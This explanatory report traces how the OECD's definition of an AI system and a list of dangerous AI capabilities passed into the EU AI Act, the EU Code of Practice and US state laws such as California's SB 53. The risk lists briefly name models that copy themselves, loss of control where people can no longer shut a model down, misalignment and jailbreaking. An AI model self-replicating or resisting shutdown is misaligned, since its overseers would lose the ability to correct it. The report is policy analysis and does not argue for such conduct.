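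"Infers how to" is the strongest candidate for wording that the OECD took from the EU. The phrase is unusual, and the Council had used it two years before the OECD did. The OECD's experts had written of "model inference" in 2019, so the idea was not new to them, but they had not made inference the test of what counts as AI. The borrowing cannot be proved without the OECD committee's papers.

### Article 3(1), Recital 12 and the Council of Europe treaty

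EU negotiators reached a political deal on the AI Act in December 2023, a month after the OECD revised its definition. Article 3(1) of the final Act shares 30 consecutive words with the revised definition, from "that, for explicit or implicit objectives" to "physical or virtual environments". The order of the outputs is further evidence that the wording came from the OECD. The Commission and the Council had both listed "content" first, but the OECD and the final Act list it second, after "predictions". The order makes no difference to what the law covers, so the drafters had little reason to change it except to match the OECD.

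The OECD deals with autonomy and adaptiveness in a separate sentence, as ways in which AI systems differ. The EU AI Act puts both inside the definition. An AI system must be "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy", but it only "may exhibit" adaptiveness. So a model that stops learning before release is still an AI system, but a tool that needs a person to carry out every step probably is not.

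Recital 12 explains how to read the definition. Like Parliament's preamble, it refers to the work of international organisations without naming the OECD. It also narrows the borrowed wording. The definition should not cover systems that use "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations", and inference must go beyond "basic data processing" through learning, reasoning or modelling. The recital names machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as the techniques that make inference possible. These are the two groups that the Council had kept from the Commission's annex and that Parliament had removed from the definition.

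The EU and the OECD define an AI system in nearly the same words but interpret them differently. The OECD treats rules supplied by people as one kind of input from which a system can infer, while the EU's AI Act does not cover a system that only executes such rules. That exclusion is in a recital, so it only guides how "infers" is interpreted.

The evidence of borrowing is clearest in the Council of Europe's AI convention. Its Article 2 repeats both sentences of the OECD definition, with "may influence" in place of "can influence". The change probably has no legal effect, because both verbs refer to possible influence. The convention's explanatory report says the definition is "drawn from the latest revised definition adopted by the OECD". But the same report distinguishes AI from simpler software in language very close to Recital 12 of the EU AI Act.

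### Colorado, Texas and California

Adams and colleagues identify the revised OECD text as a source for several state bills, including the AI Act that Colorado passed in May 2024. Colorado's definition covers any machine-based system that infers from its inputs how to generate outputs, and it omits autonomy and adaptiveness. On paper, it therefore reaches further than the EU's, because a company cannot avoid it by arguing that its tool lacks autonomy.

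Colorado also put the four outputs in alphabetical order: content, decisions, predictions and recommendations. A 2025 Texas AI law uses the same order and otherwise the same definition. The two legislatures are unlikely to have made this change independently. But Texas did not necessarily copy Colorado, because a Connecticut bill from earlier in 2024 had the same alphabetical list. That bill failed, but both states may well have drawn on it.

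The OECD's wording reached California's SB 53 through at least two intermediate texts. SB 53 defines an "artificial intelligence model" as an "engineered or machine-based system" that varies in autonomy and can infer how to generate outputs, but it doesn't list those outputs. The word "engineered" is in neither version of the OECD definition. It comes from the AI Risk Management Framework, which the US standards agency NIST published in January 2023. NIST had adapted its definition from the OECD and the ISO/IEC standard. California adopted the same wording as its general definition of artificial intelligence in 2024, and SB 53 reused it.

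SB 53 uses "model" for what the OECD would call a system. In the OECD's usage, a model is one component that a system uses to process its input. The difference rarely matters in practice, because SB 53's duties concern only *frontier models*, a much smaller group that the law defines by the amount of computation used to train them.

Adams and colleagues interviewed legislative staff and policy drafters and found that drafters often reuse definitions whole, alter them lightly or combine them, even for laws with very different aims. They also found that the assumptions behind the original text are hard to see once it has been reused. A state legislator may copy the OECD's definition from the last bill on the subject without regarding the OECD as an authority.

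### A rule system, a regression and a chatbot

Suppose that a bank uses three programs. The first rejects any loan application if the applicant's income is below a fixed amount or the applicant has missed a payment in the past year. Staff wrote both rules. The second is a linear regression, which predicts how much of a loan an applicant will repay:

repayment = *a* + *b* × income + *c* × existing debt

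A computer finds the values of *a*, *b* and *c* that give the smallest total squared error on the bank's past loans. The third program is a chatbot that answers customers' questions and is built on a large language model.

The rule system, the regression and the chatbot all fit the OECD's 2019 definition. The rule system makes decisions for an objective that the bank has set, and the regression makes predictions. The chatbot fits if the definition is read slightly generously, because its objectives come partly from training and the definition doesn't mention written answers. But its answers can count as recommendations, or as predictions of the next word.

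The 2023 text clearly covers the chatbot and also the regression, which passes its input through a model to reach an output. It probably covers the rule system too, because the OECD, in its own explanation, accepts rules as input and knowledge-based approaches as AI. The wording alone doesn't settle the question, though. A critic could say that the program doesn't infer anything, since its programmers had already decided what it should do in every case.

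The Commission published guidelines on the AI Act's definition of an AI system on 6 February 2025, four days after the definition began to apply. The guidelines break Article 3(1) into seven elements and explain that a system need not show every element in both development and use. They do not bind the courts, and the Commission expects companies to judge each system on its own features.

Under these guidelines, the chatbot is clearly an AI system and the rule system is clearly not, though a more elaborate rule system could qualify. Trincado Castán describes MYCIN, a medical program from 1972 that used rules and knowledge from doctors to make diagnoses from blood tests, and that matched or exceeded human doctors in accuracy. The guidelines count early medical expert systems like this as AI because such systems reason from encoded knowledge to a conclusion about a new patient. The guidelines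 therefore distinguish between applying rules and reasoning with them, which may be hard to do for a program with a few hundred interlocking rules.

The regression is the hardest case. It derives its three numbers from data, and under Recital 12 inference includes the ability to derive models from data. However, the guidelines exclude systems that improve or approximate "traditional, well established optimisation methods, such as linear or logistic regression". The Commission accepts that these systems can infer, but says they do not go beyond basic data processing. It treats many years of established use as one sign of this, which is a strange test because a method's age has no bearing on how it affects a loan applicant. It is also unclear whether the exclusion covers every regression or only those that speed up some other calculation.

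| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | Commission guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written loan rules | AI system | Probably an AI system | Not an AI system |
| Linear regression | AI system | AI system | Unclear |
| Chatbot | AI system, on a generous reading | AI system | AI system |

The uncertainty matters to banks because the AI Act classifies AI systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, and lenders have long used regression to make these assessments. If the exclusion is wide, a bank can avoid the high-risk rules by keeping its regression model, even if a newer model would treat applicants in much the same way.

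### Whether the definition is too broad or too unclear

Critics have made both complaints since the Commission's first draft. A definition that includes thermostats and textbook statistics doesn't seem to match what people mean by AI. Trincado Castán raises the possibility of regulating particular uses and outputs without defining AI. The Algorithmic Accountability Act of 2019, an American bill, takes roughly this approach. It covers "automated decision systems" whatever technology they use, and Adams and colleagues observe that its definition needed no update after the release of ChatGPT, while the OECD had to revise its own.

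Supporters of a broad definition usually reply that it is only the first test, and that later provisions do most of the narrowing. The EU Act, for example, places no requirements on most AI systems. Colorado's 2024 law expressly excludes calculators, spreadsheets and spell-checkers from its high-risk category, unless they play a substantial part in a consequential decision about someone. A narrow definition would also make the law easier to evade. If it covered only machine learning, a lender could avoid the law by replacing its model with hand-written rules that had the same effect on applicants.

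This reply answers the complaint about breadth fairly well, especially for the OECD. An explanatory memorandum from the OECD (2024) describes the definition as setting out what counts as an AI system "for purposes of the recommendation". A definition broad enough to include a thermostat does little harm in a non-binding text of general principles, but it does more harm when a legislature copies it into a law with fines without adding the narrowing provisions.

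The case for the definition is less convincing on clarity. A bank with a regression model has to know whether the EU's high-risk rules apply before it can comply with them, and it cannot get a firm answer from non-binding guidelines that depend on the details of each case. Defenders say that a definition needs some vagueness to survive new technology, and the OECD similarly says that applying the definition depends on complex technical considerations.

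In the United States the problem has grown since 2024, when the Supreme Court's *Loper Bright* decision ended courts' practice of deferring to federal agencies on unclear statutes. Adams and colleagues conclude that legislators now have to get their definitions right in the statute itself.

The complaint about clarity is therefore sound, but it concerns a limited group of systems, mainly older statistical tools and complex rule-based programs. It hardly matters for chatbots and other large models, because every version in the table covers them, with only the small difficulty about objectives and content under the 2019 wording.

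### "Super Intelligence" and the 2019 definition

On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed Executive Order 14434, *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (White House, 2026). It directs federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI" in their correspondence, websites, reports and other non-statutory documents. The order does not change existing laws, regulations or contracts. *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) found that some agencies' websites still used both terms in December.

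The order's definition of "superintelligence" is much wider than the technology industry's usual one, a hypothetical intellect that surpasses human abilities. Giella reports that it covers the technologies that fall under "artificial intelligence" in section 9401(3) of title 15, the definition from the National AI Initiative Act of 2020. The first half of that definition is the OECD's 2019 text. The order's definition therefore refers to human-defined objectives, does not list "content" among the outputs and includes none of the OECD's 2023 changes.

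Both Giella and the law firm Wiley Rein, in *Executive Order Rebrands AI as "Super Intelligence"* (2026), quote only the first sentence of the statutory definition. The second sentence, which is also part of the law, describes three steps, from perception to models to options. It might exclude the bank's hand-written rules, since no automated analysis produces them. The linear regression meets the definition more easily, because a computer analyses past loans, builds a model from them and uses it to make predictions. The regression, a three-number formula for loan repayments, would therefore probably be classed as "Super Intelligence" in federal terminology.

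The definition may change. Dickey notes in *AI by any other name?* that the order gave the president's science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to submit draft legislation with a federal definition of "super intelligence" and possible changes to the existing definition of AI. Only Congress can enact the legislation. Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, has predicted that from next year Congress will use "SI" only for a frontier language model that is close to superintelligence or has reached it.

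Wiley Rein warns of complications if federal terms diverge from state laws and international standards. Governor Gavin Newsom has ordered California's agencies to keep the term "artificial intelligence" whatever the federal government calls it. The federal and Californian definitions already differed before the federal change of name, because Congress has kept the OECD's 2019 wording, while California's laws use a version of the 2023 text.

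## The list of dangerous capabilities

A second borrowed passage in the EU AI Act lists dangers from the most capable models, ranging from help with building weapons to models that copy themselves. It is longer than the borrowed definition of an AI system and easier to trace. American AI companies accepted the first version in July 2023, the G7 expanded it in October, and EU legislators put most of the G7's version into Recital 110 of the Act. The EU's Code of Practice has included a shorter version since July 2025, and companies that sign the Code have to act on it.

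The table follows the list through five texts. A dash means that the passage does not cover the subject.

| Subject | White House commitments, July 2023 | Hiroshima code, October 2023 | Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | Recital 110 of the AI Act, June 2024 | Appendix 1.4 of the Code of Practice, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | "Bio, chemical, and radiological" | Adds nuclear | "Biotechnology" | Same four as Hiroshima | Same four |
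| Who might get help | — | "Non-state actors" | — | — | "Malicious actors" |
| Stages of weapons work | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | — | "development, design acquisition, or use" | Six stages, with "release" and "distribution" added |
| Hacking | Systems can "aid vulnerability discovery" | Systems can "enable" it | "Cybersecurity" | Same as Hiroshima, but in the passive | "Automated vulnerability discovery" and "attack scaling" |
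| Defensive uses of hacking skills | Yes | Yes | — | — | — |
| Physical systems | Capacity to control them | Adds interference with critical infrastructure | — | Same as Hiroshima | Critical infrastructure as a target of cyberattacks |
| Models that copy themselves | "self-replicate" | "self-replicating" or "training other models" | — | Same as Hiroshima | Possible causes of loss of control |
| Control and alignment | — | — | "unintended issues of control" | Same as Bletchley | Loss of control, as a risk in its own right |
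| Bias and discrimination | Yes | Yes | — | Yes | Only in a remark on manipulation |
| Disinformation and privacy | — | Both | Disinformation | Both | Harmful manipulation instead |
| Chain reaction | — | Up to "an entire city" | — | Same as Hiroshima | — |

### From the White House to the G7

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* sets out eight voluntary commitments. The first is to red-team new models, which means having testers attack a model or try to draw harmful behaviour out of it. It covers major public releases of generative models more powerful than any available at the time. The companies promised to give "significant attention" to five subjects:

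- biological, chemical and radiological risks, such as lower "barriers to entry" for people who want to develop or use weapons;
- cyber capabilities, such as help with "vulnerability discovery", the search for flaws in software that an attacker can exploit;
- the effects of a system's interactions and its use of tools, including control of physical systems;
- a model's capacity to copy itself or "self-replicate";
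- societal risks such as bias and discrimination.

Three months later the G7 included an expanded version of the list in action 1 of the Hiroshima code. It almost certainly came from the White House text. The two documents share 27 consecutive words in the item on cyber capabilities, including a note that such capabilities can have "useful defensive applications".

The G7 also kept some language that fits the American original better than the code. Most of the code sets out what organisations "should" do, but its list of risks is introduced as things they "commit to" examining, and a later sentence refers to "organizations making these commitments". This wording suited the companies at the White House, which were making commitments, but the G7 was giving guidance to organisations that had not yet promised anything. The White House had also said in July that it would work with allies on "a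 strong international code of conduct".

The G7 made the list longer and changed some of its terms. It added nuclear risks, the reference to non-state actors, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models. It limited the cyber item to "offensive" capabilities and replaced "aid" with "enable", which is arguably harder to meet, since a model can aid a hacker who would have succeeded anyway. The item on societal risks now included breaches of the law. Threats to democratic values and human rights became a separate item, with disinformation and harm to privacy as examples.

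The oddest addition is the risk that one event could set off a "chain reaction" affecting a whole city or community. The G7 gave no example, but a failure that spread from one company's software to a city's power supply would presumably qualify.

The Hiroshima code is also missing a comma. The White House had written of weapons "development, design, acquisition, or use", but the code has "design acquisition", which makes no sense there.

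### How the list reached Recital 110

The first two sentences of Recital 110, as published on the European Commission's *Recital 110* page, describe systemic risk in general. They mention major accidents, disruptions of critical sectors and harm to democratic processes, and say that risk grows with a model's capabilities and reach. The third sentence lists eight kinds of risk, which it attributes to what "international approaches have so far identified". The first is from the Bletchley Declaration, and the other seven correspond to the seven items in the Hiroshima code, in the same order.

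Recital 110 does not name the G7, but the errors it shares with the G7 text identify that text as its source. Both omit the comma in "design acquisition". That alone would be weak evidence, because two people can make the same mistake, but the two texts also share errors that the White House text lacks. Both refer to "an entire domain activity", evidently meaning a domain of activity, and both use the ungrammatical phrase "risks from models of making copies of themselves". Their items on the chain reaction are identical for 31 words.

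By the manuscript test, the EU's drafters must therefore have worked from the G7's version, or from a late draft of it.

One of the EU's cuts also suggests that its drafters worked from the G7's text. The G7 had written that AI could lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The EU's drafters removed the non-state actors but kept "including", so weapons development in the recital is only one example of what lower barriers might make possible. This is easy to explain if the drafters shortened the G7's sentence, but much harder if the G7 copied from the EU.

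The UK government's text of the Bletchley Declaration warns of "intentional misuse or unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Alignment here means whether a model pursues the aims that people intend it to. Recital 110 repeats this phrase exactly. The phrase is in neither the White House list nor the Hiroshima one, so it must have reached the recital by a separate route. The dates also fit, because the political deal on the Act came about five weeks after the Hiroshima and Bletchley texts.

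However, the EU itself takes part in the G7 and endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, so some of the wording it later attributed to "international approaches" may have been European in the first place. The term "systemic risks", for example, appears in the Hiroshima code just after the list, but the EU had already used it in the Digital Services Act, its 2022 law on online platforms. Without the G7's drafts, it is impossible to tell which government proposed the wording about a chain reaction.

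Among its smaller cuts, the EU dropped the G7's reminder about defensive uses, so the recital lists the ability to find software flaws only as a danger, although the people who fix those flaws need it too. The EU also dropped the G7's reference to AI systems that break the law, perhaps because it seemed unnecessary in a law.

### What members of the European Parliament told CSIS

There is also testimony from people who worked on the Act. *Advancing the Hiroshima AI Process Code of Conduct* (2024), by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, draws on conversations with officials and legislators in several G7 members. It reports that members of the European Parliament who had helped to draft the Act described some sections as "directly inspired" by the Hiroshima code. CSIS wrote this in about March 2024, roughly three months after the political deal,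 so the members were describing recent events.

The testimony has weaknesses as evidence. CSIS does not name the members or say how many there were. The Japanese government funded the paper, and the G7 produced the code under Japan's presidency, so the government had an interest in showing that the code was influential.

The paper is also unreliable on details of the Act. It gives "Article 52" as its example of an inspired section, but that number predates the final text. The words CSIS quotes are now in Article 56, and Article 52 now sets out the procedure for notifying the Commission of a model with systemic risk. In the same passage, CSIS expands "GPAI" as the Global Partnership on AI, but in the Act it stands for general-purpose AI.

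The example is also an odd choice, because the provision is about codes of practice and contains none of the G7's distinctive wording, while Recital 110 contains a lot of it. A later CSIS article by Laura Caroli, *The EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*, states that the Act "is inspired by" the Hiroshima code, but it comes from the same think tank and so is not independent confirmation.

The shared errors already prove the borrowing, so the testimony adds little on that point, but it is more useful as evidence of motive. The members told CSIS that they considered the Hiroshima code the best available starting point for the EU's own code, so at least some legislators wanted the forum text to influence the EU's code.

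### How the recital gained practical effect

The list is in a recital, which creates no duty, so it could easily have had no practical effect. It gained one because two articles of the Act left a gap and a third specified where the AI Office should look for material to fill it.

Article 55(1) requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks at Union level". Under Article 3(65), such a risk must be specific to a model's *high-impact capabilities*, meaning those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, because of the model's reach or because of harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale. The two articles name types of harm, but no particular danger such as a bioweapon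 or a cyberattack.

Codes of practice are meant to supply that detail. Under Article 56, the AI Office must encourage such codes "taking into account international approaches", and should aim for them to identify "the type and nature of the systemic risks". Recital 110 also uses the phrase "international approaches" to introduce the borrowed list, and Recital 116 repeats it in connection with the codes. The 2026 amendment to the Act did not change the instruction in Article 56.

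Article 56(1) instructs the AI Office to take international approaches into account, which does not mean adopting them. But the independent experts who led the drafting acted as if the instruction applied to them. The *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, 2024) refers to the "instructions" in Article 56(1) and makes alignment with international approaches one of its drafting principles. Its examples of such approaches are standards and metrics from AI safety institutes and standard-setting bodies, and it does not mention the G7 there. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same experts, keeps these examples.

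The final version came out in July 2025. Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter*, cite both Article 56(1) and Recital 110 when they name four "specified systemic risks" in Appendix 1.4:

- CBRN: a model makes it significantly easier for malicious actors to carry out chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks, or makes the attacks more damaging;
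- loss of control: people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model;
- cyber offence: a model enables large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks, including on critical infrastructure;
- harmful manipulation: a model helps someone to distort the behaviour or beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers.

Companies that sign the Code must identify all four risks for each model the chapter covers, and cannot dismiss any of them as irrelevant. Other risks count as systemic only if the company concludes from its own analysis that they are.

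Suppose a signatory is about to release a model that writes software. Cyber offence is on the company's list from the start. The company has to describe how an attack aided by the model might unfold, test what the model can do, estimate the risk and decide whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the company must add safeguards and assess the risk again.

A company must consider discrimination, because the Code lists non-discrimination among the examples that signatories "will draw upon". The company then asks whether the risk is specific to high-impact capabilities, has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. If it concludes that the risk fails any part of this test, it need not analyse discrimination further as a systemic risk.

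Samwald and colleagues note that following the Code is not "conclusive evidence" of compliance. A developer that has not signed the Code must still meet the duty in Article 55. Such a developer could argue that help with chemical weapons is not a systemic risk, but it would probably lose, because a recital lists it as one.

### How much of the borrowed wording survives in the Code

The items on CBRN and cyber offence clearly derive from the White House list of July 2023, which used the phrases "barriers to entry", "vulnerability discovery" and "operational use". The drafters rewrote the sentences around these phrases, and the new sentences do not repeat the mistakes in the Hiroshima code.

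The Code combines separate items from earlier texts as possible causes of a single risk, loss of control. One is "misalignment with human intent or values"; the link between control and alignment comes from the Bletchley Declaration. Another is self-replication, from the White House list. A third, "autonomously creating or improving AI models", seems to come from the G7's "training other models".

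Harmful manipulation has the weakest connection to the earlier texts. The Hiroshima code and Recital 110 mention disinformation, which concerns false content. The Code covers the deliberate distortion of beliefs or behaviour, which someone could achieve with true but selective information. The reference to a chain reaction remains only in another appendix, which lists the potential to trigger "chain reactions" as one of six features that can contribute to a risk being systemic.

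The Code also restores, in a different form, the idea behind the G7 text's reminder about defensive uses, which the EU had cut. A recital encourages safeguards that reduce a danger while preserving useful capabilities, and gives the example of biosecurity measures that don't unduly hold back medical research.

Citing Recital 110 gave the drafters legal support for their choice of the four risks, but it doesn't prove that they took the risks from it. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher and one of the chairs, had warned publicly about several of these dangers, and large AI companies had published safety policies on much the same subjects. The surviving phrases are better evidence of borrowing, at least for CBRN and cyber offence.

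### What the drafts dropped

The first draft, published on 14 November 2024, listed six risks that signatories would have had to treat as systemic. These were versions of the final four, plus the automation of AI research and "large-scale discrimination". The draft also mentioned major accidents and large-scale privacy infringements, but only as further risks that companies might identify.

Parts of the draft were closer to Recital 110 than the final text is. The draft described discrimination against "individuals, communities, or societies", and manipulation with "risks to democratic values and human rights". Both phrases nearly match the recital's borrowed wording, but neither appears in Appendix 1.4 of the final text, eight months later.

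Hugging Face, which runs a platform for sharing AI models, objected to most of the list. Its paper *EU AI Act* (2024) argued that the categories followed the safety policies of a few large developers and favoured remote dangers over likelier ones. The company called loss of control "speculative" and considered CBRN risks remote. It was more worried about companies deploying immature AI on a huge scale, and gave the example of faulty AI-written code causing an outage like the one that followed a defective update from the security company CrowdStrike in 2024. Hugging Face judged which dangers were remote in December 2024, and models have become far more capable since.

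Hugging Face's account of the list's origin is consistent with the textual evidence. The White House list was a set of commitments by large developers, so a list based on it would probably reflect their priorities.

The final Code is consistent with one of Hugging Face's earlier arguments, that automated AI research is not a risk in itself and at most contributes to other risks. The Code no longer includes automated AI research among the specified risks, but it lists the capability to automate AI research as a possible source of risk. The published texts do not show whether Hugging Face's comment led to this change.

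Discrimination caused a much larger dispute. In its comments on the first draft, the Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT, 2024), a digital rights group, asked for a broader description of the risk and objected to the qualifier "large-scale". Later drafts instead gave discrimination less weight. The *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from December 2024, separated "selected systemic risks" from "additional risks for consideration". By the third draft, in March 2025, discrimination and privacy were both on the optional list of additional risks.

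The strongest protest came from people who had negotiated the Act. In *Letter to Virkkunen about AI code* (2025), Benifei, Artigas, Voss and colleagues complained to the responsible Commissioner that assessing risks to fundamental rights and democracy had suddenly become voluntary. Brando Benifei had led the negotiations for Parliament, and Carme Artigas had represented the Council. They and six others wrote that this "was never the intention of the trilogue agreement", the deal between Parliament, the Council and the Commission. They argued that the code's drafters had confused the question of which models belong in the Act's top category with the question of which risks their developers must assess. The Act uses a model's capabilities to answer the first, but in their view the developer of a model in that category must assess every systemic risk it poses, including risks to rights.

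In *Civil society's urgent warning* (2025), a group of civil society organisations also criticised the third draft for leaving child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images to voluntary measures. The EU has since dealt with part of this problem through the Act's ninth ban.

CDT's *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) quotes the drafters as saying that they made these risks optional because the risks are "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act or other laws". They named the EU's laws on data protection, online platforms and digital markets. CDT inferred a second reason from the text, which is that the drafters counted a risk as a "systemic risk" only if it results from a model's high-impact capabilities.

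CDT answered the first reason law by law:

- The AI Act's main protections for fundamental rights apply to AI systems, not to the models inside them. A product can contain a very powerful model without being high-risk itself. Even if it is high-risk, the company selling it usually can't redesign a model that another company made.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
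- The Digital Markets Act applies only to designated "gatekeeper" companies and does not require them to assess risks to rights.
- Data protection law does apply to some models, but regulators were still working out how, case by case.

This reply is convincing. A developer could release a powerful but biased model without having to assess the bias at the level of the model under any of these laws. But the reply doesn't show that the Code was the right place to fill that gap.

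The drafters have a stronger case for the narrow reading. Article 3(65) says that a systemic risk must be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of a model, and a recital cannot override an article. But the definition also refers to fundamental rights, which supports a broader reading, so the Act is not as "crystal clear" on the point as the negotiators said.

CDT cited research on dialects to argue that discrimination met the restriction. Larger language models understood African American English better than smaller ones, yet could show more prejudice against it. This suggests that some discrimination grows with scale, but does not quite establish that the risk is specific to the most advanced models, since smaller ones can be prejudiced too.

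The critics have the better argument about international approaches. The part of Recital 110 that the EU attributes to those approaches includes bias, discrimination and harm to privacy. The G7 included all three, and bias and discrimination had been on the White House list from the beginning. CDT therefore called the third draft an international outlier. The final appendix has the same problem, because it cites Recital 110 as a ground for its four risks but omits several others named in the same sentence of the recital.

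The final Code partly addressed the critics' concerns. Risks to fundamental rights are now one of five general types that every signatory must consider, and the examples include discrimination, privacy, child sexual abuse material and non-consensual intimate images. But companies still decide for themselves whether any of these risks is a systemic risk for a particular model.

### The hope that following the G7 code would count

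The members of Parliament who spoke to CSIS supported developing the Hiroshima code until it met EU requirements, so that a company following it would have a "presumption of conformity" with the EU's code of practice. Regulators would then have assumed that the company complied unless evidence showed otherwise. CSIS recommended that the G7 expand its code by February 2025, when CSIS expected the EU to need a draft. It warned that the code's existing actions were "too vague" for developers to implement without further detail.

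By February 2025, the G7 process had produced the OECD's reporting framework, under which companies report how they apply the Hiroshima code of conduct. The framework does not turn the code's actions into precise requirements. Meanwhile, the EU wrote its own Code of Practice through a process with more than 1,400 participants. In guidance last updated in July 2026, the European Commission presents the EU Code as a "simple and transparent way" to demonstrate compliance, and it gives the Hiroshima code no comparable role.

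The hope was probably unrealistic from the start, because not even the EU's own Code creates such a presumption. According to Caroli's CSIS article, the original Article 56 came close, because the Commission could formally approve a code and give it "general validity within the Union". The 2026 amendment removed that option. The Commission now assesses whether a code is adequate and publishes the result.

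Signatories to the EU Code "may be able to rely on international standards" where these cover the same topics. The Hiroshima code is unlikely to qualify because it is a set of general actions, not a technical standard. A developer that has already tested a model for the dangers in the G7's list can still reuse some of that work in the EU, but it must show that the tests meet the EU Code's more detailed requirements.

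## From company pledges to required safety frameworks

Recital 110 and the Code of Practice list the dangers that a developer should look for in a model. A *safety framework* is a developer's written account of how it assesses severe risks and what it will do when they reach set levels. In 2023 such frameworks were voluntary company policies. Since January 2026, California law has required the largest developers to publish and follow one. The same duty starts in New York in January 2027 and in Illinois in January 2028. Companies that sign the EU's Code also commit to having a framework.

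### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, and OpenAI published a first version of its Preparedness Framework that December. OpenAI rated models from low to critical in four risk areas, including cybersecurity and CBRN weapons. It planned to release a model only if safeguards brought every rating down to medium or below. Company documents therefore included thresholds, tests, safeguards and a release rule before any law required them.

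On 21 May 2024, at the start of the Seoul summit, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The companies included the large American developers, Mistral AI of France, Samsung and Naver of South Korea, Zhipu of China and two organisations from the United Arab Emirates. Each promised to publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" before the next summit, in France, according to the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy documents (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*, 2024).

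In its press release, the UK government expected companies that "have not done so already" to publish safety frameworks, so some frameworks were older than the pledge. More companies joined later. The UK government last added names to its page *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) in February 2025, and CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* counts 20 signatories. CSIS also thinks governments probably negotiated the text with AI companies in the weeks before the summit, which would explain why it fits company practice so well.

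The safety framework was new, but part of the text was older. Before the numbered promises, the companies affirm eight "current best practices", from red-teaming to work on the world's greatest challenges. These repeat the eight White House commitments of July 2023 in the same order and partly in the same words, including the promise to protect "proprietary and unreleased model weights".

The companies also changed the Bletchley Declaration's definition of frontier AI slightly. They dropped "today's" before "most advanced models", so the pledge seems to apply to whichever models lead at any given time. They left out narrow AI as well.

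### The pledge, clause by clause

The commitments have eight numbered paragraphs. The table follows the five promises that matter most for later law, and adds the penalties and dates.

| | Seoul commitments | EU Code of Practice | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act (amended) | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | Levels at which severe risk is "intolerable" | Measurable tiers for the main risks | Thresholds for capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Same as California | Same as California |
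| Mitigations | Explain how they keep risk within the thresholds | Must hold up against attempts to break them | Describe the approach | Describe "in detail" | Same as California |
| No deployment if risk stays too high | Yes | Yes, by the company's own criteria | No | No, though the original Act had a ban | No |
| Publication | Yes, with exceptions | Full text to the AI Office, at most a summary to the public | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions | Yes, with redactions |
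| Accountability | Assign roles and resources | Assign roles and resources | Describe internal governance | Describe internal governance | Same, plus a yearly outside audit |
| Maximum penalty | None | Fines under the AI Act | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Framework duty starts | May 2024 | August 2025 | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2028 |

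At Seoul the companies agreed to set thresholds at which severe risks, "unless adequately mitigated, would be deemed intolerable". They also agreed to explain how they chose the thresholds and to take advice on them from trusted actors, including their home governments where appropriate. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* is stricter. Its signatories divide each of the four specified risks into measurable tiers based on what a model can do, and at least one tier must be higher than the model has reached. They also estimate when they will have a model that passes the highest tier reached so far.

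California's version of the threshold is looser than Seoul's. According to the statute's text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a developer describes the thresholds it uses to identify models with "capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk". New York and Illinois use the same wording. A threshold at Seoul was a limit, but in California it may only trigger closer attention.

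None of these texts sets a capability threshold; each leaves that choice to developers. SB 53 does put numbers on catastrophic risk (more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, from one incident). Those numbers set how severe the harm must be, but developers still have to decide which test results are cause for concern.

The companies promised to explain what mitigations they would use to keep risks within the thresholds, such as changing a model's behaviour. The EU Code also requires safeguards to be robust enough against people who try to defeat them, for instance by jailbreaking (finding prompts that get around a model's refusals). California's SB 53 only requires a developer to describe its approach to "applying mitigations" and has no test of whether they work, so a company that honestly described weak safeguards would probably comply. METR, a nonprofit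 that evaluates AI models, considers New York's framework requirement more detailed than California's because New York requires developers to describe "in detail" how they handle each subject.

The most demanding promise companies made at Seoul was "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if mitigations could not keep risks below the thresholds. The EU Code has a close equivalent, under which signatories proceed only if they have determined that the systemic risks are acceptable. Otherwise they must hold the model back, restrict it, or withdraw or recall it, as necessary. Each company judges this by its own criteria but must justify the result in a report to the AI Office before release. The Commission's enforcement powers since August 2026 also include model recalls, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes.

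No American state law contains the promise to stop. California's SB 53 covers how a developer reviews its assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy", but the statute itself does not prevent release after a bad result. New York came closest with the original RAISE Act, which banned deploying a model that would create "an unreasonable risk of critical harm", according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). An amendment in March 2026 removed the ban. The states can still enforce the promise against a company that has written it into its own framework.

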